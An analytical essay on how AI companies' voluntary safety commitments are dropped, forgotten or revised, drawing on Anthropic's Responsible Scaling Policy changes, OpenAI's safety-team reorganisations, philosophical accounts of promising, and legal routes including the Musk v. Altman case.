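Deciding to drop a promise is the easiest of the three to document when a company announces it. After Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Engadget notes that the company's rising valuation could also explain the change. Whatever the motive, Kaplan's statement shows that Anthropic dropped the commitment deliberately.

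In its reply to senators, OpenAI reinterpreted its 20% compute promise, saying it had always meant the figure to cover safety work in general. A document from July 2023 giving that reading would support the claim. Without one, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI held that reading all along or adopted it after the complaints.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case. A new manager may find a promise in an old email, dislike what it requires and choose the narrowest reading the words allow. A company that never writes down its promises can expect to forget some of them, so not keeping records is partly a decision too.

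### How a company forgets

The simplest way for a company to lose track of a promise is for the person who made it to leave. This seems to have happened at Inflection. Its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman was running the company when it signed the White House pledge in July 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, another co-founder and most of the staff, and Inflection shifted from its own chatbot towards selling AI to businesses. Afterwards, it did not answer MIT Technology Review's questions, missed the Seoul deadline and scored zero on model weights in the study by Wang and colleagues.

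Inflection signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024, two months after Suleyman, its founder, left, so the new management missed a deadline it had accepted itself. His departure therefore doesn't explain all this very well, and most other signatories also got a zero. A company that has lost most of its staff and changed its business may have fewer people to write a framework, and less reason to. Nothing public shows what Suleyman's successors knew about the 2023 pledge.

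The people who moved to Microsoft joined a company that had signed the same White House pledge, so its terms still applied to them. But if Suleyman had privately promised a testing institute something on Inflection's behalf, the people who remembered the promise would have been at a company that had not made it, and those still at Inflection might never have heard of it.

A company can also dissolve the team that was supposed to deliver. OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since 2024.

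| Date | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI dissolved it, and some members moved to similar work elsewhere in the company |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness, which advised on preparing for very capable AI | OpenAI disbanded it as its leader left, and members moved to other teams |
| Early 2026 | Mission alignment | OpenAI disbanded it and moved its seven staff to other teams |
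| July 2026 | Safety | OpenAI merged it with research, and the head of safety left |
| July 2026 | Preparedness, which assesses catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it, which OpenAI disputes |

Safety staff left OpenAI between reorganisations. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a count by Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who spoke about the test in India. He said about 30 people had been working on the long-term safety of highly capable AI, and only about 16 remained by August 2024. He did not think they had coordinated their departures, and described "people sort of individually giving up". The count is one critic's estimate. OpenAI did not dispute it in the statement Goldman quotes, but said it was proud of its safety record.

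The mission alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. Sam Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead it in September 2024, the same day Mira Murati announced she was leaving, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Leike and Sutskever had left in May, so within about five months OpenAI had lost three of the people who knew most about the compute promise.

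None of these changes shows that OpenAI forgot a particular promise. Work can continue under another name, and it may even go better. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI put safety and research under one new vice-president. This may have brought safety staff closer to the people who train the models. But outsiders who had an understanding with the old team have to find out who took over each part of the work, and whether anybody told that person about them.

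In the preparedness case, outsiders couldn't be sure whether the team was gone. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relayed the news on 17 August. By the next day, OpenAI had replied that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A testing institute that had an arrangement with the team would have done well to ask OpenAI in writing for a named contact.

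A promise can also end up with nobody clearly responsible for it even when no one leaves the company. OpenAI described its mission alignment team as a support function whose work now runs through the whole company, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*. Spreading work this way may suit a general aim, such as explaining the company's mission to staff, but it suits a promise with a deadline much less well. If everyone is responsible for sending a report by 1 March, each person can assume that somebody else has sent it.

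Finally, the person responsible for the promise may not be involved in planning the release. Suppose a policy manager has agreed to the 14 days of access, but the product team usually sets its launch date only ten days ahead and tells the policy team then. The company breaks the promise even though the manager remembers it. To prevent this, the product team needs to know about the promise before it picks a date. There is little public evidence of how often this happens, because both the promise and the launch plan are usually private.

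### Anthropic's missing pledge

Even public promises, which should be harder to lose, can get lost because the pages that list them change. Anthropic launched a page listing 72 voluntary commitments from the previous 16 months, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. That is about one a week, although the count presumably includes the separate terms of joint pledges. Few people inside or outside a company could remember that many.

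The Midas Project reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had removed the White House pledge from its "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" page. By then, Anthropic had also renamed the page "Transparency Hub". The deleted text included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech. Anthropic appeared to have given no notice, and it left up a later White House pledge on AI-generated sexual abuse images, as OODA Loop noted.

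Jack Clark replied that the removal was unintentional and "isn't a change in substance", and that the company was working on a fix. The timing looked suspicious, because Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI less than two months before, and research on bias was out of favour in Washington. But a redesign of the page is a plausible innocent explanation. The later version groups Anthropic's work by topic and has a separate section on sexual abuse images. If the company was already moving to that layout in March, it may have left out the broader 2023 pledge because that pledge, unlike the one on images, had no obvious place there.

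Anthropic restored the pledge. A copy of the page from 28 August 2025 lists the 2023 commitments fourth among eight sets. Restoring it supports Clark's account, although a company that had removed the text on purpose might also have put it back after the criticism. A message from before the removal discussing whether to drop the pledge would be strong evidence against Clark's account, while a web designer's list of sections to merge would support it.

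The restored entry is less useful than it could be, because readers have to work out for themselves which of Anthropic's practices are meant to fulfil the 2023 White House pledge. Most sections of the page end with a line listing related commitments, such as the Seoul pledge. None of these lines included the White House pledge in the August 2025 copy or when Anthropic updated the page on 23 July 2026, so readers have to look for it in the list at the end of the page.

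Anthropic now also keeps old copies of the page, one for each half-year since January 2025. These make changes much easier to see, but a copy from June wouldn't show that a pledge had disappeared in March and come back in May.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes companies' answers to questions about how they manage AI risks. In its report, Anthropic answers several of the questions by referring readers to named sections of its Transparency Hub. One answer refers to "Security During External Testing", but by August 2025 the section's title began with "Cybersecurity". Readers can still find the section, but they will see its current text, which may differ from what it said when Anthropic filed the report.

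This happens at other companies besides Anthropic. Wang and colleagues note that companies "often deprecate documents on their websites" (retire them) and bury others several layers deep. Companies have good reasons for this, since an old safety page can mislead customers about a current product. But a company can then lose a point in a study like theirs for something it did and once documented.

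The US National Archives keeps a copy of the Biden White House website, including both versions of the 2023 pledge. A banner on the site, which appears for instance on the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) about building permits, describes the material as "frozen in time" and warns that some links may not work. Nobody can quietly edit the pledge there, but nobody will add a note when a company keeps or breaks it either.

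### When the recipient moves on

The Biden administration promised to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", as quoted by Wang and colleagues. It set up no other means of monitoring the pledge, so the reminders could be expected to stop when it left office in January 2025. The companies' promises did not end then, because nothing in the pledge ties them to one administration.

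The Trump administration obtained its own accord in September 2026. Of the six signatories, all but xAI had also signed the 2023 pledge. A president has little to gain from following up on promises that companies made to a predecessor from the other party, and the companies may assume that only the newest text counts. The 2026 accord focuses on audits and internal controls. Both sides could therefore forget the older promises to mark AI-generated content and publish reports on each model, even if no company withdraws them.

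Government institutes have also changed. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US government turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names did little harm by themselves, and that August Anthropic listed both bodies under them among the organisations that had tested its models. A change of remit matters more, because if a company had promised the British institute its test results on bias, it could have stopped sending them in 2025 and perhaps nobody there would have asked why.

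Recipients also rely on outsiders to track promises, and outsiders stop too. When a one-person project such as AI Lab Watch no longer updates its list of commitments, the old entries can stay online, and readers may think a promise from 2024 is current when the company has since replaced it. Journalists tend to return to a pledge on its anniversary, if at all. Even after one year, a review could not establish what the White House commitments had changed, according to the summary in the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). Their effect gets harder to establish every year, as fewer people remember what each company was already doing in July 2023.

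### Where organisations keep what they know

Management researchers have studied this problem for decades, mostly in factories and shops. The standard account is James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson's *Organizational Memory*, from 1991. They define organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's history that it can use in present decisions. This information is held in five places inside the organisation (individuals, culture, work procedures, roles and the physical workplace) and in outside archives such as former employees, regulators and the press. They also distinguish keeping information from retrieving it. An organisation can have a document on its servers for years and still make decisions without anyone consulting it.

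Later researchers measured how fast organisations forget. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied American shipyards that built cargo vessels during the Second World War. The yards got faster with experience, but the benefit of past experience faded by about a quarter each month, which would leave only about 3% after a year. Worker turnover did not seem to explain the loss. Peter Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) returned to the wartime shipyards and estimated a much slower loss of around 5% a month, which would leave a little over half after a year. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), a study of aircraft production, gives a similar figure, with about 39% of experience lost in a year.

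Turnover seems to hurt performance in some workplaces. In *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman followed the US stores of a large retail chain for 48 months. On average, stores with more turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. But the damage was concentrated in stores whose managers let employees deviate from standard procedures, and higher turnover did no measurable harm where managers enforced those procedures.

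These studies measure skill at repeated work, so their rates don't apply directly to promises. A written promise doesn't fade as a welder's skill does, but staff may need a promise about model access only two or three times a year, while shipbuilders used what they knew every day. That gives staff more time to forget that the promise exists. The retail result applies best, because a new employee who follows a release checklist can keep a promise on it without knowing who made it or why.

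A promise may exist only in an email thread between three people at an AI company and a director at a testing institute. Under Walsh and Ungson's scheme for where organizations store memory, such a promise has little to preserve it beyond the emails and what those four people remember.

| Place | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Three people's memories and their copies of the thread |
| Culture | Nothing, unless staff talk about the promise |
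| Procedures | Nothing, unless someone adds it to the release checklist |
| Roles | Nothing, unless keeping it is part of somebody's job |
| Workplace | Nothing |
| Outside archives | The director's copy |

By Kokotajlo's count, about 14 of 30 safety staff (47%) left OpenAI within months. If only one of those 30 had known of a promise, there would have been roughly a 47% chance that this person left. If three had known, the chance that all of them left would have been about 10% (0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47), assuming each decided independently. In practice, people who know of the same promise often work on the same team and may leave over the same dispute, so the real figure would be higher. The 10% figure also leaves out people who stay but move to other work and stop thinking about the promise.

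*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) lists resistance to single points of failure as a mark of a resilient institution, and ranks frontier companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements it compares. The email thread exists in more than one copy, but the copies aren't equally useful. After the three employees leave, their messages may survive on the company's servers, but a successor would have to suspect there was a promise before searching for it. The director's copy is the most likely to resurface, because the institute is the party that would notice if access didn't come. If the director has also moved on, the institute may not notice.

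## When is a changed promise a broken one?

A company accused of breaking a promise can answer that it never made one, or that it has replaced the promise with something better. Judging these answers requires a view of what makes a promise binding and a way to tell a fair revision from a breach.

### Two accounts of what binds

On one account, a promise binds because the speaker explicitly undertakes to do something. Saying "I promise" creates a duty and gives the recipient a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) reports that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described that right as a temporary authority over the speaker in one specific matter. The recipient can insist on the promise or waive it. In Roman law, the undertaking was explicit because one party asked "Do you promise?" and the other answered "I promise". David Hume thought it as mysterious as transubstantiation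 that words could create a duty. Joseph Raz, a modern defender of the account, replies that people have this power because it is valuable in letting them cooperate and depend on one another.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon instead bases the duty on the expectation that the speaker knowingly creates. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, quotes his rule, Principle F, in full. It applies to a speaker A and a recipient B when:

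1. A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do X unless B agrees otherwise;
2. A knows that B wants to be sure of this;
3. A is trying to reassure B, and has good reason to think it has worked;
4. B knows all this about A;
5. A wants B to know it, and knows that B does;
6. B knows that too.

A must then do X, unless B consents to A not doing it or A has some special justification. This holds even if A never used the word "promise". But as Thomsen (2011) explains in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, A can easily avoid the duty by adding "I may change my mind". Scanlon thinks adding this warning is so little trouble that nobody could reasonably reject the rule.

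The standard objection to Scanlon's account is that it is circular. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) gives an example in which A promises to mow B's lawn. A has to mow it because B expects it, but B expects it because A has to. Scanlon replies that it is already wrong to mislead people about what one intends, so if B believes that A takes this seriously, B has a reason to think A intends to mow the lawn, and therefore to expect it. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argue that only an existing social practice of promising can create the expectation. Van Roojen's *Scanlon’s Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* defends Scanlon by pointing out that Principle F does not require the expectation to come before the duty. The problem is less pressing for companies, since a recipient usually has other reasons to trust them, such as their past conduct.

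### An impression nobody corrected

The two accounts can conflict when listeners form an impression and the company doesn't correct it, as critics say happened before the release of Claude 3. Suppose an executive explains to an investor over lunch why it would be reckless for the company to release the strongest model on the market. The next day the investor writes, "I'm glad you've ruled that out. I'm investing $10 million on that basis." Nobody at the company replies, but it takes the money and releases the strongest model on the market two years later.

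If a promise requires an explicit undertaking, the company made no promise. The executive gave an opinion, and the investor can't turn it into a promise by writing an email. But Lewinsohn notes that people can promise just by saying "I will" in the right setting, so the exact words at lunch still matter.

Scanlon's account depends more on what the company knew and intended. The lunch alone may not have been enough, since the executive may have been explaining a strategy without trying to reassure anyone. Once the company read the email, it knew what the investor expected and why it mattered. If it then kept quiet to get the money, its silence looks like a deliberate attempt to maintain that expectation, and Principle F plausibly applies. The principle doesn't apply if nobody at the company read the email. Outsiders would rarely know which had happened.

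Lewinsohn gives an example that counts against Scanlon. Jacob's father is afraid that Jacob will join the army. To reassure him, Jacob explains that he opposes the war, has bad shins and plans to go to college with his girlfriend. He is sincere, but he doesn't give his word. Later the relationship ends, he changes his mind about the war, and he prepares to enlist. Jacob seems to meet all of Scanlon's conditions, yet Lewinsohn thinks he doesn't owe it to his father to stay at home, though he would if he had promised. By the same reasoning, an executive who gives sincere reasons for restraint has not promised restraint, and the company may act differently if the reasons change.

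But the investor has a stronger complaint than Jacob's father, because the investor handed over money. Scanlon has weaker principles for such cases, which allow someone who has created an expectation to warn the other person or compensate them for their losses instead of fulfilling it. The company could have met this duty with a one-line reply before it took the money. A tracker could fairly record that the company failed to correct an impression it knew about and gained from, without recording a broken promise. Some of Anthropic's critics wanted little more than such a correction. One wrote that they would have been much less unhappy if Anthropic had said plainly that it never meant to make a binding commitment about frontier models.

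### The missing definition of ASL-4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a formal policy, but disputes over its revisions have produced the fullest public argument about when a company may drop a promise. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. In September 2023 Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know the next level's requirements before it had to meet them.

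In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and a journalist pointed out that the company had not fully defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was nearing a threshold, and the current policy did not describe these in detail.

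The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer must propose any change, and the board must approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to hold itself accountable.

Anthropic has a good case that it revised this promise rather than broke it, because it changed the policy about seven months before the release. It is also debatable whether the promise had come due, since the company applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without determining that the model needed them. But Anthropic gave poor notice of the change. The main list of changes on its website did not mention the dropped commitment, so readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find out. Critics also complained that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements about a week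 before the release, and a change made so soon before a rule starts to matter is harder to defend.

### The third version of the policy

In February 2026 Anthropic went much further and dropped the commitment to pause. In version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and plans to report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

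In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the change, which he led and had been pushing for since February 2025. He argues that the value of a rigid commitment depends on its author's foresight, because a commitment meant to make it harder to do the wrong thing later can, if badly chosen, make it harder to do the right thing.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy went wrong at the higher levels. People understood these levels to require protecting model weights against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. The company cites a RAND report that described security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the requirement in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, while rivals continued.

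He also does not think a pause would have persuaded anyone else to stop. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work on such evidence might look alarmist. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the pressure he felt to declare that models fell short of the thresholds could also have given a misleading picture of the risk.

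Karnofsky believes that stated goals can bring much of the same benefit without these side effects. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts it would have done so without something like the policy. But he thinks the policy worked mostly because everyone at the company knew its leaders had publicly declared the goal. If a team misses a goal in the new roadmap, the company will be embarrassed and performance reviews will reflect it. He compares this to a runner who goes faster when aiming for a personal record than when aiming for a world record. He admits he can't be confident it will work.

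Zvi Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks that if Anthropic wasn't going to keep the commitment, it was right to admit this in advance, and he doesn't argue that it should pause merely because it once said it would. But he insists that it broke important promises. He thinks a company can be right to break a promise and still be accountable for breaking it, and for having made a promise it was always likely to break. He argues that people had relied on these promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another in future.

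Some of the evidence that people relied on the policy is in the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In almost every conversation, he said, they contrasted the policy with any vague promises about the capability frontier and told him to hold Anthropic to the policy. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the commitment to pause.

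Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what and who made important decisions because of it. It is reasonable to ask for those specifics. Habryka's account is first-hand evidence of the assurances, and one Anthropic employee conceded that many colleagues had made the commitments sound more ironclad than version 3 treats them. There is much less public evidence that particular people took jobs or gave money because of the assurances.

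The two sides also disagree about how much freedom Anthropic had reserved to change its policy. Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. Mowshowitz replies that the escape clause in version 2 was narrow. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Under version 3, Anthropic can be the first to pass such a threshold. This changed the promise itself, whereas using the escape clause would have been consistent with keeping it.

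Habryka argues that a company has not committed to pause if it can change the commitment at any time. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had earlier defended its policy as a clear commitment to pause under certain conditions. He now says he meant only that the policy made those conditions clear, not that Anthropic would never change them.

On Scanlon's account, Anthropic's right to revise its policy is much like saying "I may change my mind", so the policy by itself created only a modest duty to follow the current version and be open about changes. But employees weakened that qualification when they told outsiders to hold the company to the policy. If those assurances were promises, they were informal commitments separate from the policy, and Anthropic could not release itself from them by having its board amend the document.

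Anthropic had also made a related promise to governments, the Seoul pledge. It clearly met the pledge's requirement to explain changes to its framework publicly. But a policy with no commitment to pause is harder to reconcile with the signatories' promise not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case.

### Tests for a fair revision

Five questions run through these disputes.

| Question | Definition of ASL-4 | Version 3 |
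|---|---|---|
| Did the company give notice? | Months ahead, but in a place few would look | Before a pause was due, but publicly only on the day of the change |
| Did it give reasons? | Briefly, when a journalist asked | Yes, at length |
| Had anyone relied on the promise? | No known case | Probably, but with few details |
| Who gained? | Anthropic, which had less to prepare before a release | Anthropic, and perhaps the public if its risk reports are franker |
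| Did the recipient agree? | No | No |

The recipient's agreement to the change matters most, because it releases the company from the original promise. If a company promised a testing institute 14 days with each new model and now wants to offer five, it can ask the institute to agree. When a policy is addressed to the public, it's unclear who could agree on the public's behalf. Approval by Anthropic's board doesn't count as the recipient's agreement, because Anthropic made the promise.

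If the institute refuses to accept the change, the harm depends on how much notice it got and how much it had relied on the promise. If the company tells the institute six months ahead, the institute has time to make other plans. If the company waits until the week of the release, the institute has already turned down other work. Good reasons may justify the change, and they let outsiders judge it on its merits, as Karnofsky wants, but the institute still hasn't consented to it.

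If people gain from revising a promise, that is mainly evidence about their motives. One commenter on LessWrong complained that people were discussing version 3 without mentioning how much money Anthropic's leaders stood to make when the company went public. That financial interest is a reason to examine the leaders' arguments more carefully, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong. A company is more believable when its revision goes against its own interests.

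By these tests, Anthropic revised its policy openly in 2026 and less openly in 2024. It had a greater obligation to anyone its staff had personally assured, and a public announcement on the day of the change gave those people no time to object. If a tracker marks such promises as "revised", it should also record the old wording, the date of the change and when the old promise would have taken effect. Otherwise a company could avoid ever being recorded as breaking a promise by rewriting each one a week before it came due.

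### Companies that never promise

Anthropic faced this criticism because it had made a demanding promise. After the ASL-4 dispute, someone on a forum suggested a watchdog with a "wall of shame" for companies that backpedal on safety. A commenter who appears to be Zach Stein-Perlman objected that this would discourage companies from making specific promises that outsiders could check. The commenter added that a company that makes real promises and breaks some tends to be better than one that makes none.

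Some evidence supports this worry. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy in 2023 if he had shared the view that loosening it later was dishonourable. Anthropic is already cautious in this way in the new policy. It has begun having outsiders review its risk reports, but it has committed to such reviews only for much more capable models, partly because it might regret an earlier commitment if it couldn't find a suitable reviewer. Mowshowitz would answer that public anger enforces voluntary commitments. If companies could drop promises without provoking anger, they might make more of them, but the promises would be worth less.

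Stein-Perlman thinks compliance matters less than how safe a company is on course to be, because most promises are weak. That is a good reason not to treat a record of kept promises as a safety rating. But a testing institute deciding whether to turn down other work for a company still needs to know whether that company keeps its word.

The person who suggested the watchdog then proposed a table that would give companies some credit for promising. Each column would be a company and each row something that AI companies ought to do. A cell would be green if the company does it, orange if it has only said it would, and black if it has done neither. Stein-Perlman called this progress, but still thought that statements about the future were too easy to make to deserve much attention.

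Three invented companies, judged on five safety practices, show what the table gets right and where it fails. All the promises have come due.

| Company | Promised | Done | Broken promises | Colours in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 green, 2 orange |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 green, 4 black |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 orange |

A simple count of broken promises ranks B above A, although A does three times as much. The coloured table corrects this, but it also makes C look better than B on four of the five practices, even though C has done nothing. Any company could turn its whole column orange just by publishing promises.

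Ranking "promised but not done" above "never promised" makes sense while a promise is pending, because the company has at least given others something to hold it to. Once the deadline has passed with its promises unmet, C is no safer than a company that stayed silent, and anyone who relied on those promises is worse off. The table would work better if orange applied only to pending promises and broken ones had their own colour, ranked no higher than black.

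## When can the law hold a company to an informal promise?

To sue over an informal promise, the recipient has to show that the promise was part of a bargain, that relying on it caused a loss, or that it misled people whom a particular law protects. California law and US federal law matter most because many of the leading AI companies are based in California.

### Five legal routes

A contract needs an offer that the other side accepts, terms clear enough for a court to apply, and *consideration*, which means each side gives or promises something in exchange. A contract can be oral, although one that nobody could perform within a year usually has to be in writing. Normally only the parties can sue. Many informal commitments fail for lack of consideration. If a company offers a testing institute early access to a model and the institute promises nothing back, the company has only offered a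 gift. If the institute agrees in return to keep its findings confidential until the release, the two may well have a contract, even if neither thought of it as one.

*Promissory estoppel* allows a court to enforce some promises even if the recipient gave nothing in return. In California, the recipient has to show that the promise was clear, that relying on it was reasonable and foreseeable, and that doing so caused a loss. If the institute turned down $50,000 of other work because the company had promised in writing to give it access to the model for two particular weeks, it would have a plausible claim, though a court might award it the $50,000 instead of ordering the company to provide access. This is close to Scanlon's weaker principles, which also allow compensation. English courts generally allow promissory estoppel only as a defence, so a British institute could not sue on that basis.

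Consumer-deception law covers claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without proving the company meant to deceive anyone. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and some states also let customers sue. A promise not to train models on customers' private chats is an easy case, because people may choose a chatbot for that reason. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order governing the company's conduct and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

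Securities law protects people who buy and sell investments, including shares in private companies. An investor who sues for fraud generally has to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that would matter to investors, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring its own case without showing that anyone lost money. Courts tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements, such as "we take safety seriously."

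Lying to Congress under oath is perjury. It is also a federal crime to knowingly make a materially false statement, sworn or not, in an investigation or review under a congressional committee's authority. Only the Justice Department can prosecute, but Congress can refer cases to it.

OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team would face problems on every route.

| Route | Who could act | Main difficulty |
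|---|---|---|
| Contract | A researcher who took a job on those terms | Showing that a blog post became part of the job offer |
| Promissory estoppel | A researcher who turned down other work because of the promise | The wording is ambiguous, and the researcher may have lost no money |
| Consumer deception | The FTC or a state attorney general | Few customers choose a chatbot by how much compute one research team gets |
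| Securities law | An investor or the SEC | Proving that OpenAI knew the promise was false and that it mattered to investors |
| False statements to Congress | The Justice Department | OpenAI made the promise in a blog post |

A researcher who stayed at OpenAI because of the promise probably has the best claim, but a court would still ask what the researcher lost by staying. Investors would find it even harder to show a loss, since OpenAI could use any compute it withheld from the team to make money. Mira Murati's reported comment that the commitment had never been realistic would help prove that OpenAI never meant to keep it, but only if its leaders already considered it unrealistic in July 2023.

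Jason Kwon's 2024 letter to senators is a more natural subject for the law on false statements. In it, he said the 20% had always covered safety work across the company. A prosecutor would have to prove that he knew this was untrue. The letter might also fall outside that law, because he was replying to a group of senators and not necessarily to a committee's inquiry.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business is the most thorough legal test of an AI company's early assurances. Musk co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in August 2024, arguing that he had given the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

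Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers described the evidence in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw. In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing about how to raise more money. Musk told the others to leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Sam Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told a board member who worked for Musk that he would like to continue with that structure.

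Altman expressed an opinion and Brockman a preference, and either could change, so neither reply is quite the firm commitment Musk had asked for. But Musk had made clear that his funding depended on the answer, so he had some reason to take their replies as promises.

The lawsuit also revealed Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, after discussing OpenAI's future with Ilya Sutskever, he wrote that they wanted a "b-corp", a kind of for-profit company. He did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Gonzalez Rogers thought the notes could suggest an intention to deceive. On a more charitable reading, Brockman was trying to avoid a promise he might not keep. But he had already reassured Musk, and in January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

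Musk's lawyers tried several ways of turning these exchanges into legal claims against OpenAI.

| Claim | What Musk had to prove | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Implied contract | The parties' conduct showed an agreement, which OpenAI broke | Musk gave it up in October 2025, when the judge made him narrow his case |
| Fraud | OpenAI's leaders knowingly misled him to make him rely on them, and he reasonably did so at a loss | Musk dropped it just before the trial |
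| Constructive fraud | They breached a duty of trust, and he relied on them at a loss | Musk dropped it just before the trial |
| Breach of charitable trust | He gave money for a specific charitable purpose, and OpenAI used it for something else | The judge dismissed it as too late |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI unfairly kept a benefit at his expense | The judge dismissed it as too late |

The fraud claim fitted Brockman's notes best. In California, a promise implies that the speaker intends to keep it, so making one without that intention can be fraud. Musk would have had to prove what Altman and Brockman intended in 2017, and to explain why he relied on their assurances when, by his own testimony, he had begun to suspect that year that they were swindling him. *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the judge let him drop both fraud claims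 on 24 April.

The charitable trust claim depended less on anyone's intentions. OpenAI argued that a donor has no right to enforce such a trust, but Gonzalez Rogers disagreed. She cited a case in which a California court let a foundation sue the University of California, Los Angeles for failing to appoint anyone qualified to a professorship the foundation had paid for. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had lost the right to sue by giving much of the money through intermediary charitable funds.

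That left the question of whether Musk had attached conditions to his donations. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, and OpenAI's lawyers maintained that his donations were unconditional. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she found the emails "highly suggestive" but considered whether a trust existed "a toss-up". In January 2026 she decided that the evidence was strong enough for a trial.

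The jury never decided whether OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit. The verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about whether Musk had sued in time, The Decoder (2026) noted. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit*.

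Goldman (2026) described the time limit as three years in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers had explained in January that the limit for unjust enrichment was two years. The period starts when the person suing discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. Musk sued in August 2024, so he had to show that he could not have known enough before August 2021 for a three-year limit, or before August 2022 for a two-year one.

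Musk said he learned the full truth in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. OpenAI could point to much earlier warnings. Altman had sent him draft terms for a for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement of it in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

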